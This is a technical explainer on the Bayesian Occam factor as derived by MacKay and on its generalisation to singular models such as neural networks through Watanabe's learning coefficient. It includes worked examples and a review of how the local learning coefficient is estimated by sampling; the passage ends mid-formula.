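# The Occam factor and the learning coefficient: Bayesian complexity penalties for neural networks

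## What the Occam factor is and how MacKay derived it

In Bayesian model comparison, the Occam factor measures how much a model is penalised because its parameters could have taken many different values. A flexible model can nearly always fit the data at least as well as a simpler one, so a comparison on fit alone would favour the most flexible model. The Occam factor offsets this advantage, and it follows from the rules of probability, so the penalty doesn't have to be added by hand. It is named after Occam's razor, the maxim that an explanation should be no more complicated than necessary.

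The physicist David MacKay popularized the term "Occam factor" in machine learning in the early 1990s. His Caltech doctoral thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models* (1992), applied it to neural networks. MacKay's formula relies on an approximation that often fails for these networks. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe later found a formula that holds for them when data are plentiful. It replaces half the parameter count with a number called the learning coefficient.

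### Likelihood, prior, posterior and evidence

A model H, in this setting, has two parts. One is a rule that gives every possible data set a probability once the parameters w have definite values. The probability that this rule gives to the data D that actually turned up is the likelihood, P(D | w, H). The other part is the prior, P(w | H), a probability distribution over the parameters before anyone has seen the data. Bayes' theorem turns these into the posterior, the distribution over the parameters after the data are in:

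posterior = likelihood × prior / evidence

The evidence, or marginal likelihood, is the probability that the model as a whole gives to the data, with the likelihood averaged over the prior:

P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | w, H) P(w | H) dw

People who fit a single model usually ignore the evidence because it does not depend on w, but it matters when they compare two models. MacKay explains in the textbook chapter *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (2003) that the odds between two models after seeing the data equal the odds before, times the ratio of their evidences.

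The evidence penalises flexible models because the probabilities a model assigns to all possible data sets must add up to one. A model that could have produced many different data sets has to divide its probability among them, so each gets a small share. The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice* illustrates this with three dice of six, twelve and sixty sides. Someone rolls one out of sight and reports a 5. All three dice could have produced it, with probabilities of 1/6, 1/12 and 1/60, so the report favours the six-sided die by two to one over the twelve-sided and by ten to one over the sixty-sided.

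### The sequence −1, 3, 7, 11

MacKay's best-known example asks for the rule behind the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people answer "add 4" and expect 15 and 19 next. Replacing each number x with −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11 fits the sequence just as well, but gives −19.9 and 1043.8 as the next two numbers. Hardly anyone finds this second rule plausible, and MacKay's calculation shows how much of that judgement the evidence can account for.

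Each rule belongs to a general theory with free parameters. The arithmetic theory has two, the first number and the integer to add, and MacKay lets each be any whole number from −50 to 50. That makes 101 equally likely values apiece. Only one pair reproduces the data, so the evidence is

1/101 × 1/101 ≈ 0.0001

The cubic theory has four parameters: the first number, as before, and three coefficients, which MacKay takes to be fractions with a numerator between −50 and 50 and a denominator between 1 and 50. (With real-valued coefficients the probability of hitting the sequence exactly would be infinitesimal.) Some fractions can be written in several ways. Within these limits −1/11 has four forms, from −1/11 to −4/44, while 9/11 also has four and 23/11 has two. The evidence is therefore

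1/101 × 4/(101 × 50) × 4/(101 × 50) × 2/(101 × 50) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹²

If both theories are equally probable at the start, the odds are about forty million to one in favour of "add 4". Each theory gives the data probability one at its best-fit parameter values, so the evidences above are equal to the Occam factors. The exact odds depend on the parameter ranges. If the added integer could lie anywhere from −500 to 500, the odds would drop to about four million to one, still strongly in favour of "add 4".

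### From one parameter to many

Most models have continuous parameters and noisy data, and then the evidence is an integral. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, starts with a single parameter. In many problems the product of likelihood and prior, as a function of w, has one sharp peak, at the most probable value w_MP. The area under a sharp peak is roughly its height times its width. The height is the likelihood at w_MP times the prior density there, and the width is the range of values that remain plausible after the data, the posterior width. If the prior is flat over some long interval, its density is one divided by the length of that interval, and

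evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width)

The Occam factor is the posterior width of w divided by its prior width. If the prior allows w anywhere between 0 and 100 and the data narrow it to a window of width 1, the factor is 1/100. MacKay treats the model as a hundred alternative submodels, of which the data rule out all but one. A model that fits only when its parameter lies in a very narrow window gets a heavy penalty, even if it has just one parameter.

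For k parameters, MacKay replaces the posterior by a Gaussian centred on its peak, a step that goes by the name of the Laplace approximation. The shape of the Gaussian comes from the Hessian A, the matrix of second derivatives of minus the log posterior at w_MP, which describes how sharply the peak curves in each direction. The volume under a k-dimensional Gaussian of unit height is (2π)^(k/2) (det A)^(−1/2), and so

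Occam factor ≈ P(w_MP | H) × (2π)^(k/2) × (det A)^(−1/2)

The determinant is the product of the curvatures along the principal axes of the peak. Sharper curvature gives a smaller volume and so a heavier penalty. The formula is exact for the linear models with Gaussian noise that MacKay studied in 1992. For other models, MacKay appealed to the central limit theorem, expecting the posterior to become more Gaussian as data accumulate.

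The formula also shows how the penalty grows with the number of data points, n. For independent observations the log likelihood is a sum of n terms, so its curvature grows in proportion to n. If the data constrain all k directions, det A grows as n^k, and minus the logarithm of the Occam factor becomes

(k/2) log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows

Each parameter's error bar shrinks as 1/√n, so each parameter adds ½ log n to the penalty. With ten parameters and 1,000 data points, the leading term of the penalty is about 35 in natural logarithms, and ten times as much data adds only 11.5. A model too simple to fit the data loses log evidence faster, in proportion to n. This is why MacKay's plot of log evidence against the number of polynomial terms rose steeply and then fell gently.

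MacKay writes in the 1992 paper that a complex model "will be penalized with a larger Occam factor". This wording can mislead, because the factor is a number below one that multiplies the likelihood. By "larger" he means a heavier penalty, and so a smaller factor. The 2003 chapter uses "stronger" instead.

### Where the name comes from, and what the factor is not

In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed that scientists should give laws with fewer adjustable parameters a higher prior probability. Jeffreys later developed significance tests that could favor a simpler law over one with extra parameters that fitted about as well. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, report that Jeffreys never explicitly described this result as a form of the razor. (William Jefferys, an astronomer, is a different person from Harold Jeffreys.) They credit that step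 to Edwin Jaynes in 1979 and, independently, to Smith and Spiegelhalter (1980), who wrote of a "fully automatic Occam's razor" and connected it with the Schwarz criterion, a model selection rule with the same (k/2) log n penalty.

In 1988, Stephen Gull, a Cambridge physicist, split the evidence into a best-fit likelihood and a remaining factor, and MacKay cites him for the term "Occam factor". Fowlie's review *It's all in your head* (2026) defines Gull's version exactly, without a Gaussian approximation, as the evidence divided by the maximum likelihood. The factor is at most one because the evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and an average cannot exceed the maximum.

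Wrinch and Jeffreys's proposal acts through the prior odds between models, whereas the Occam factor is part of the evidence and applies even when the prior odds are equal. MacKay insisted on this difference. In an exchange that Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia, published as *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay called anyone who biases models towards simplicity for an arbitrary reason "deluded and dangerous", and recommended using models as big as one believes in. On this view, the preference for simpler models is a side effect of doing the inference properly.

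Gelman accepted MacKay's example, in which the data help determine how wiggly a curve is. He objected to Bayesian calculations that report, for example, a 60% probability that a coefficient is exactly zero. He would rather keep the coefficient and shrink it. This objection concerns which models are compared and doesn't dispute how the evidence is calculated.

Prior odds still matter. Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis is that the observed data were certain to occur. It has no free parameters, and no hypothesis can have higher evidence. MacKay answers that it belongs to an immense family of similar hypotheses, one for each possible data set, so each deserves only a tiny prior probability.

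### Dependence on the prior widths

The more serious objection is that the Occam factor divides the posterior width by the prior width, so the choice of prior width also sets the penalty. Fowlie tests this on Jeffreys's example of a falling body, comparing a quadratic law, s = ut + ½at², with a cubic law that adds a term ct³. Under a Gaussian prior for c, centred on zero with a width of 50 m/s³, four measurements of height favour the quadratic law by a factor of about 120.

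That factor can be broken down by measurement. The first measurement favours the quadratic law by a factor of 1.2 and the second by 2.9. These two measurements roughly determine the quadratic law's two parameters, so it predicts the third precisely, while the cubic law still allows a broad range. The third measurement contributes a factor of about 18, and the fourth only about 2.

Fowlie then varies the prior width. For widths far below 1 m/s³ the preference disappears, because a cubic law with a negligible cubic term makes the same predictions as the quadratic. The right width depends on what the cubic term represents. Someone looking for a drift in the strength of gravity would expect c to be tiny, but a large value would not be surprising for a fluttering sheet of paper.

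The objection is correct that the Occam factor depends on the width of the prior. An infinitely wide prior would drive the factor to zero, so MacKay rules out improper priors (those that do not integrate to one) in model comparison. He replies that the prior is part of the model. Two models with the same equation but different priors make different predictions about the data, so they should have different evidences.

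MacKay also uses the data to help choose the prior's width. In *Bayesian Interpolation*, a constant α sets how tightly the prior is concentrated around zero, and MacKay computes the evidence for each value of α. For one set of 37 noisy points, the best value was 2.5, with an error bar from 1.3 to 5.0. MacKay says he was uneasy about this at first because it looks like choosing the prior after seeing the data. The strict procedure averages over all values of α, but using only the best one is a good approximation when the evidence for α has a sharp peak.

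α itself still needs a prior. MacKay estimates that reasonable disagreement over this prior shifts the log evidence by about 1 either way. Fowlie's factor of 120 is 4.8 in natural logarithms, so a shift of 1 would be noticeable there. It hardly matters when the log evidence differs by 20 or 30 between models, as it does for several of MacKay's. The choice of prior matters most when there is little data or when nobody has thought about the prior.

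### Parameters that cost nothing

MacKay's experiments show that the penalty is not a parameter count, although the term (k/2) log n makes it look like one. MacKay fitted the same 37 points with radial basis functions, which are identical bumps spaced evenly along the axis, each with an adjustable height. Once there were enough bumps to cover the range, adding more did not lower the evidence, even with well over 37 bumps. The width of a bump limits how fast the fitted curve can vary, so extra bumps between the old ones allow no significantly new curves. Models with more than 50 bumps of one type had a natural log evidence about 28 higher than that of the best polynomial, which had 38 coefficients.

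MacKay's experiments with splines (smooth interpolating curves, built here from sines and cosines) show the role of the prior even more clearly. He kept the basis functions the same and changed only the prior, through an exponent p that controls how strongly the prior suppresses high frequencies. Extra terms bring a penalty when p is 0 or 1, but not when p is 3, 4 or 6.

To count the parameters that do matter, MacKay follows Gull and defines an effective number of parameters, γ. The calculation uses coordinates in which the prior is equally tight in every direction, with strength α. In each direction a, the number λ_a measures how sharply the data alone fix the parameter. Then

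γ = Σ λ_a / (λ_a + α) = k − α Trace(A⁻¹)

Each term in the sum lies between 0 and 1. A direction adds 0.9 to γ if the data constrain it nine times as strongly as the prior does, and 0.1 if the prior constrains it nine times as strongly as the data do. The Occam factor also depends on λ_a and α. With a Gaussian prior, the ratio of posterior to prior width along direction a is √(α / (λ_a + α)). When the data barely constrain a direction, λ_a is far below α, the ratio is close to one, and the direction adds almost no penalty.

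This also repairs the formula for large n. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (1991), MacKay shows that, with α at its most probable value and under an assumption about how the significant λ_a scale, minus the log evidence behaves as

misfit + ½ (γ log(n/γ) + γ)

Here γ stands where k stood, and only well-determined parameters pay the ½ log n.

### One minimum at a time

The same paper applies the method to neural networks. Training a network often means minimising the error on the data plus a weight-decay term, which is α times half the sum of the squared weights. Up to constants, the data error is minus the log likelihood and the weight-decay term is minus the log of a Gaussian prior, so a minimum of their sum is a peak of the posterior.

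The posterior has one such peak for a linear model with a Gaussian prior, but many for a neural network. Training finds one of them, and which one depends partly on the random starting weights. Integrating over all the peaks is infeasible for all but the smallest networks, so MacKay expanded the log posterior to second order around the peak that training had found and applied the Gaussian formula there. The result is a local evidence, which is that peak's contribution to the full integral. MacKay computed it separately for each of a hundred trained networks.

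Some of the peaks are copies of one another, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. A network with eight hidden units therefore has at least 8! = 40,320 equivalent versions of a typical solution. *Bayesian Interpolation* says to multiply the evidence by the number of copies, which here adds 10.6 to its natural logarithm. The correction is the same for typical solutions of one architecture, so it cancels when one compares them.

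The Occam factor can therefore rank two solutions of the same network under the same prior. If both fit the data equally well and have weights of similar size, the one in the broader basin has the larger local evidence, because more of the surrounding parameter space fits nearly as well. The calculation assumes that the total error curves upwards in every direction around the minimum and is close enough to quadratic there for a Gaussian to approximate the volume well. This assumption is often false for neural networks.

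## How singular learning theory generalises the penalty

A neural network often has directions in parameter space along which its output does not change. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same for every input.

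The loss, here minus the log likelihood per data point, is constant along such a direction. At a minimum of the loss, the curvature in that direction is therefore zero, which makes the determinant of the Hessian zero. The Gaussian formula divides by the square root of this determinant, so with a uniform prior it would give an infinite Occam factor, although the exact factor cannot exceed one.

MacKay's Hessian A also includes the curvature of the prior, which keeps the determinant above zero. The Gaussian formula then correctly gives no penalty for a direction in which the loss is completely flat, but it fails when the loss has zero curvature at the minimum and still rises further out. For example, in a model with one parameter w, a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, and a loss of w⁴ per data point, only the prior has curvature at the minimum, so the formula gives an Occam factor of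 1 for any amount of data. With 10,000 data points, the exact factor is about 0.07.

MacKay makes this assumption when he drops every term of the log posterior after the second-order one. In a footnote to *Bayesian Interpolation*, he wrote that the quality of this approximation depends on the problem, but that he expected posteriors in general to be "dominated by locally gaussian peaks". The approximation relies on the peak narrowing as data accumulate, because close to its centre the quadratic term outweighs the higher ones. This fails if the quadratic term is zero. His correction for relabelled hidden units doesn't help, because it counts separate copies of a peak, and here the equivalent solutions form a continuous curve or surface.

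In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau, Furman and colleagues call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. (At a parameter that reproduces the true distribution, this matrix is the Hessian of the average loss.) Every other model is singular. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) lists mixture models, factor models, hidden Markov models and neural networks as singular.

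Liam Carroll's tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* shows that we can repair the penalty by counting only the directions in which the loss curves, if the remaining parameters have no effect on the loss and can be deleted. But it also gives a two-parameter loss whose Hessian is zero at the minimum. This count would assign that model an effective dimension of zero, even though moving its parameters changes the loss.

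### Volume instead of curvature

Watanabe's theory, set out in the 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, starts from the volume of nearly optimal parameters. Let L(w) be the loss averaged over the true distribution of the data, and let w₀ be a parameter that minimises it. V(ε) is the share of the prior that falls on parameters whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

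V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is always a positive rational number. The whole number m is its multiplicity. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out, and halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Lau and colleagues describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. A small λ means that good parameters are plentiful.

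In a regular model with k parameters, the nearly optimal region is an ellipsoid whose radii shrink as √ε. Its volume shrinks as ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2.

Some singular cases are just as easy to work out. Let every parameter have a uniform prior between −1 and 1.

- For the loss w², the excess is below ε when |w| < √ε. The share is √ε, so λ = 1/2.
- For w⁴, the condition is |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.
- For w₁² in a model with two parameters, w₂ is free and the region is a strip. The share is again √ε, so λ = 1/2.
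- For w₁²w₂², which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses as an example, the condition is |w₁w₂| < √ε. The region is a cross around the two axes, and its share is √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). So λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The table also includes the regular loss w₁² + w₂² for comparison. Its last column gives the average of exp(−n × loss) over the prior at n = 10,000, which is the model's Occam factor if the loss on the sample equals the average loss.

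| Loss | λ | m | Share of prior with excess loss below 0.0001 | Occam factor at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.009 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 0.09 |
| w₁² (w₂ free) | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.009 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.05 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008 |

For w², the integral is Gaussian and the factor equals ½√(π/n), or 0.0089. For w⁴, it equals about 0.906 × n^(−1/4), or 0.091. The negative logarithms of these factors are 4.7 and 2.4, close to the 4.6 and 2.3 given by λ log n alone.

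When the loss is a product of even powers, λ is one divided by the largest exponent, and m is the number of parameters with that exponent. Most losses are not products, so Watanabe uses resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of variables that turns any analytic loss (one that equals its Taylor series near each point) into a product of powers.

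The calculation must also account for how the change of variables stretches or shrinks volumes. For w₁² + w₂², we can substitute w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), and the factor 1 + v² can be ignored because it is never zero. The substitution also scales small areas by |u|. A volume factor of |u|^h changes λ from one over the exponent of u in the loss to (h + 1) over that exponent. Here h = 1 and the exponent is 2, so λ = 2/2 = 1, as it should be for a regular model with two parameters.

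The learning coefficient depends on the true distribution as well as on the model. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) derives it exactly for models that explain correlations among observed variables by a few hidden factors. With ten observed variables and two factors, the model has dimension 29, half of which is 14.5. The paper's formula gives λ = 14.5 if the true distribution is a typical one that requires both factors, 12.25 if one factor generated the data, and 10 if the variables are independent. The same model is therefore penalised less when the true distribution is simpler than the model allows.

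### Watanabe's theorem

For large n, the free energy, which is minus the log evidence, satisfies

free energy = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where L_n is the average loss on the n observed data points. The bounded term is random but does not grow with n.

The formula follows from a rough argument. An excess loss of ε multiplies the likelihood of the whole data set by exp(−nε), which hardly matters while ε is below 1/n. The evidence is therefore roughly the likelihood at w₀ times the volume V(1/n). The volume adds −log V(1/n) to the negative log evidence, which equals λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant.

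This has the same form as MacKay's product of the best-fit likelihood and the Occam factor. In the negative logarithm, n L_n(w₀) corresponds to his misfit term, and λ log n − (m − 1) log log n is the part of the penalty that grows with n. In a regular model, λ = k/2 and m = 1, so this part reduces to (k/2) log n.

The match is not exact, because MacKay evaluates the likelihood at the parameter fitted to the sample, while w₀ is the best parameter for the true distribution. The fitted parameter's likelihood on the sample is always at least as high as that of w₀. In a regular model with k parameters, its log likelihood is higher by about k/2 on average. This gap does not grow with n, so it belongs in the bounded term.

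Only some accounts of the theory call this penalty an Occam factor. Lau and colleagues use "Occam's factor" for the part of the free energy that competes with the loss. Levine writes of a "complexity penalty", and the title of Carroll's second tutorial, *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, refers to the razor. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression from coding theory in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They construct a code that sends a model and then the data encoded with that model, and show that its length exceeds that of coding with the true distribution by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a bounded term.

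Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, checks the formula against exact evidence. Rao's regression model has d parameters, but only r combinations of them affect the predictions, so λ = r/2. The Schwarz criterion uses d/2 and overstates the penalty by ((d − r)/2) log n. With d = 6 and r = 1, the excess is about 23 at n = 10,000. In simulations, the Schwarz criterion's error grew with log n at low rank and disappeared at r = 6. Using r/2 removed the trend at every rank.

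The theorem also clarifies the earlier dispute about prior widths. As Drton and colleagues note, λ is the same for every smooth prior that is positive everywhere. Doubling the width of a uniform prior halves the Occam factor for both w² and w⁴, which adds 0.69 to the free energy at any n. This addition is part of the bounded term, so with enough data it becomes small compared with λ log n.

When a model predicts the next data point by averaging over the posterior, its expected loss is about λ/n higher than that of the true distribution. The evidence is a product of such predictions, one for each data point given the earlier ones, so the next point's loss is the amount it adds to the free energy. Going from n to n + 1 points increases the free energy's penalty term, λ log n, by about λ/n. At n = 10,000, the expected excess loss is about 0.05 for a regular model with 1,000 parameters and 0.005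 for a singular model of the same size with λ = 50. This result is for Bayesian averaging and may not hold for a network trained by SGD.

### What the theorem assumes

The data must be independent draws from one distribution. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) states the same restriction for its own results. The parameter space must be closed and bounded, the prior must be positive around the optimal parameters, and the log likelihood must be analytic in the parameters. The kink in a ReLU at zero makes this last condition doubtful for many networks. Carroll thinks the results can probably be extended to such cases.

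If the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, few other conditions are needed. Otherwise, Watanabe adds a condition called relatively finite variance, which requires that all optimal parameters give the same predictions and that the log likelihood ratio between an optimal parameter and any other not fluctuate too much relative to its mean. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data, but they also point out that the conditions are sufficient and not always necessary.

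The result is also asymptotic. The bounded term stays bounded as n grows, but it can still be huge for a big model. In a regular model it contains the log prior density and half the log determinant of the Fisher information, to which every parameter contributes. For a network with more parameters than data points, it could easily outweigh λ log n. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) starts from this limitation and develops a version of the theory that holds at finite n.

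### λ and the effective number of parameters

In MacKay's formula for large n, γ/2 multiplies the logarithm just as λ does here. (His λ_a, with a subscript, are curvatures and not learning coefficients.) For the two-parameter loss w₁², the data contribute a curvature of 2n along w₁ and none along w₂. With prior strength α,

γ = 2n / (2n + α)

which approaches 1 as n grows. So γ/2 approaches 1/2 and agrees with λ. In Rao's regression γ approaches r, and the two agree again. MacKay had in effect already solved the case in which every direction is either properly curved or completely free.

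γ and λ give different penalties when the loss is w⁴. The curvature at the minimum is zero, so γ is zero and gives no penalty, while λ = 1/4 gives a penalty of 2.3 at n = 10,000. They also differ for w₁²w₂². Weight decay moves the solution to the origin, where the whole Hessian of the loss is zero, so γ is again zero.

These figures use the average loss. In a finite sample, noise usually gives a direction like this some curvature. In a regression whose slope is w² and whose true slope is zero, the curvature at the fitted parameter is of order √n, compared with n for a regular parameter. That is still far above a fixed α when n is large, so γ approaches 1 and γ/2 becomes too high instead of too low. As n grows, each direction's contribution to γ/2 approaches either 0 or 1/2, so it cannot settle at 1/4.

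### Choosing between two solutions

The theorem also applies to part of the parameter space. Lau and colleagues restrict the evidence integral to a small ball around one solution w*, much as MacKay computed a local evidence for each trained network. The free energy of the ball has the same form, but uses the loss at w* and a local learning coefficient (LLC), λ(w*). They require w* to be a local minimum of the average loss and at least as degenerate as any equally good parameter in the ball.

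In a regular model, every solution has the same coefficient, k/2. A broad basin can still have more evidence than a narrow one, but only through a term that stays bounded as n grows. In a singular model, the coefficients can differ, and the advantage of the simpler solution grows with log n.

Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B, with λ = 10 for A and λ = 50 for B. Leaving out the smaller terms,

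free energy of A − free energy of B = 0.01 n − 40 log n

At n = 10,000 the difference is 100 − 368 = −268, so nearly all the posterior is around A, the less accurate solution. At n = 100,000 it is 1,000 − 461 = +539, and nearly all the posterior is around B. The switch comes near n = 42,600 and is abrupt, because each extra data point there shifts the log odds by about 0.009 toward B. About 1,100 more data points take the odds from 150 to one for A to 150 to one for B.

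The switching point is sensitive to the bounded terms of A and B, and moves by about 11,000 data points if they differ by 100. The switch still happens, because a term proportional to n must eventually exceed one proportional to log n. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* shows the same change in a one-parameter model with two wells, where numerical integration gives the posterior directly.

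If A and B were equally accurate, there would be no switch, because the difference would be −40 log n and the odds in favour of A would grow as n^40.

### Rescaling the parameters

Many researchers have tried to measure how simple a solution is by using the Hessian to measure how flat the loss is around it. Lau and colleagues cite an objection from Laurent Dinh and colleagues (2017) that rescaling a network's weights can change the Hessian without changing the function the network computes.

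Parameters that give identical predictions can differ in curvature. Consider­ing a model that predicts w₁w₂x, with true slope 1 and loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the parameters (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit perfectly, but the largest curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and 200 at (10, 0.1). By a flatness measure, the second solution is fifty times sharper. The learning coefficient is 1/2 at both points, because at each one the data constrain one direction and the other runs along the curve of perfect solutions.

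The evidence for a whole model doesn't depend on the choice of parameters either, provided that the prior changes with them. Measuring w in centimetres instead of metres divides the curvature of the loss by 10,000. But the posterior and prior widths both become 100 times larger, so the Occam factor stays the same. A measure that uses only the Hessian leaves out the prior width, so it changes with the units.

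The local evidence around (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) can still differ by a constant factor, because the solution moves but the prior does not. The coefficient of log n is the same at both points. Lau and colleagues prove that this coefficient is unchanged by any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse. Near the solution, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that lies between two positive constants, so V(ε) changes by at most a constant factor and keeps its exponent.

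A change of parameters can alter the learning coefficient λ if its inverse is not smooth. Substituting w = u³, whose inverse is not smooth at w = 0, turns the loss w² into u⁶, and with a uniform prior on u, λ drops from 1/2 to 1/6. This prior defines a different model because it puts far more probability near w = 0 than the original prior does. Carrying the original prior over to u instead introduces a volume factor proportional to u², which keeps λ at (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2.

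## What measurements on trained networks show

### MacKay's robot arm

MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, tested the evidence on a simulated robot arm. He trained about a hundred small networks, each on 200 noisy examples, to predict the position of the arm's hand from its two joint angles. He then computed each network's local evidence and compared it with the network's error on new data.

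The networks that fitted the training data best did not have the lowest test error. The Bayesian evidence peaked at 10 to 12 hidden units, but many networks with low evidence also had low test error.

MacKay attributed the poor correlation between evidence and test performance to the prior, which applied the same weight decay to every weight. This makes little sense when the weights have different units. For example, measuring the hand's position in centimetres instead of metres makes the output weights 100 times larger but doesn't change the input weights. MacKay therefore divided the weights into three groups and gave each its own decay constant. The new prior had higher evidence, and under it, networks with high evidence also performed well on test data. MacKay called this correlation "extremely good" and treated the earlier poor correlation as a useful sign that something was wrong with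 the model.

He believed that the Gaussian approximation broke down above about 19 hidden units. A network of that size has 97 parameters, and the 200 examples supply 400 output values, or about four per parameter. Many modern networks have far less data per parameter.

In *Bayesian Backprop in Action*, Thodberg extended the method to pruned networks and applied it to spectroscopy. The networks with the highest evidence generalised well there too. But MacKay acknowledged that nobody had yet established a theoretical link between evidence and generalisation.

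### When evidence and test performance part

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that the link between the evidence and generalization is weak even when the prior is reasonable. Someone choosing a trained network wants to know how well it will predict new data, but the evidence measures how probable the training data were under the model before training.

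Suppose a quantity with true value 0.2 is measured 100 times with noise of standard deviation 1, and the measurements also average 0.2. Model A fixes the value at 0. Model B estimates it, with a Gaussian prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000. B's best fit has a log likelihood 2 higher than A's, but its Occam factor is about 1/10,000, which lowers its log evidence by 9.2. The evidence therefore favours A by about 1,350 to one. Yet A's expected loss on a new measurement is 0.02 above the minimum, while the loss of a model like B is typically only 0.005 above it. The evidence would start to favour B at about 500 measurements.

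Lotfi and colleagues offer the conditional marginal likelihood as a partial remedy. It updates the prior on the first part of the data and scores the model only on its predictions of the rest. If the first 20 measurements also average 0.2 and only the other 80 are scored, the odds become about two to one in favour of B.

In experiments, the ordinary evidence could be negatively correlated with the test performance of trained neural network architectures. Choosing prior settings by maximising the evidence could lead to underfitting or overfitting. The conditional evidence tracked generalisation better over a range of data sizes, but it requires choosing how much data to set aside for the update.

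They still consider the evidence well suited to comparing fixed hypotheses, and say it has been very successful for tuning Gaussian processes, a family of flexible regression models. Their criticism therefore doesn't undermine MacKay's derivation, but the good correlation he found on the robot arm may not hold for other networks.

In this example, the width of the prior causes the trouble. It contributes 6.9 of B's penalty of 9.2, and λ log n contributes the other 2.3. A direct measurement of λ would not include the 6.9.

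### How to estimate the local learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a typical trained network exactly, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw weights near the trained solution w*, with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × loss). β is an inverse temperature, so a smaller β lets the samples reach higher losses.

When the multiplicity is 1, the low-loss volume scales as ε^λ, so the excess loss of the samples follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ. For the loss w², for example, the samples have variance 1/(2nβ), so their average excess loss is also 1/(2nβ), and the estimate of λ is 1/2, the correct value.

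In practice the procedure has four steps:

1. Start at the trained weights and record their loss.
2. Move the weights slightly downhill on a random batch of data, pull them back a little towards w*, and add Gaussian noise.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and discard the early samples, taken before the loss has levelled off.
4. Average the loss over the remaining samples, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

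The sampler in the second step is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each update takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, following Watanabe's method for estimating the free energy. With a million data points, nβ is about 72,000, so a solution with λ = 50 should show an average rise in loss of only 0.0007. The pull towards w* is meant to keep the samples from drifting to a different solution. Lau and colleagues conjecture that a suitable pull leaves the coefficient unchanged, but have not proved it.

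### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks offer a direct test because Miki Aoyagi derived their exact learning coefficient in 2024. These networks have many layers but no nonlinear units, so they compute a single matrix product. Many different sets of weights give the same product, which makes the model singular. The learning coefficient tends to fall as the network gets deeper, even though the number of parameters rises.

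Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and ran 54 to 100 experiments in each class. Their estimates of the learning coefficient were close to the exact values in every class, except in some runs where the sampler diverged. The estimates remained accurate when the starting point was a solution found by SGD instead of the true weights.

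For a small ReLU network, the estimates agreed with those from a slower sampler that uses the full data set and corrects its numerical errors. In another test, Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude without changing the network's output. The estimate stayed the same, as the theory requires, but only after they had adjusted the sampler's step sizes by hand to match the rescaling.

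Most larger networks have no known learning coefficient λ to check an estimate against. For a network with 1.9 million parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, the estimate was around 1,000, whereas a regular model of that size would have a λ of about 930,000. The estimate varied little over 80 training runs, which suggests that the procedure is repeatable but doesn't rule out bias.

Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR10 image set. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so the LLC reflected a difference that the training loss did not. But changing the learning rate changes many things about a network, so the experiment doesn't establish that the lower LLC caused the better accuracy.

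### How far the estimate depends on its settings

Lau and colleagues consider the sampler's step size the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the samples stay too close to w* and the estimate comes out low. If they are too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the sampler diverge. An estimate can also be negative, because the samples sometimes have a lower loss than w*.

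In practice the estimate depends on the sampling temperature, although in theory the temperature cancels out because the estimator multiplies by the same nβ that controls the sampling. Urdshals and colleagues report that β = 1/log n did not give stable estimates for the Pythia models, a family of open language models. They used nβ = 30 instead, with a pull of strength 300 towards w*.

A quadratic loss shows what the pull does. If the loss has curvature h in some direction and the pull has strength g, that direction contributes

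½ × nβh / (nβh + g)

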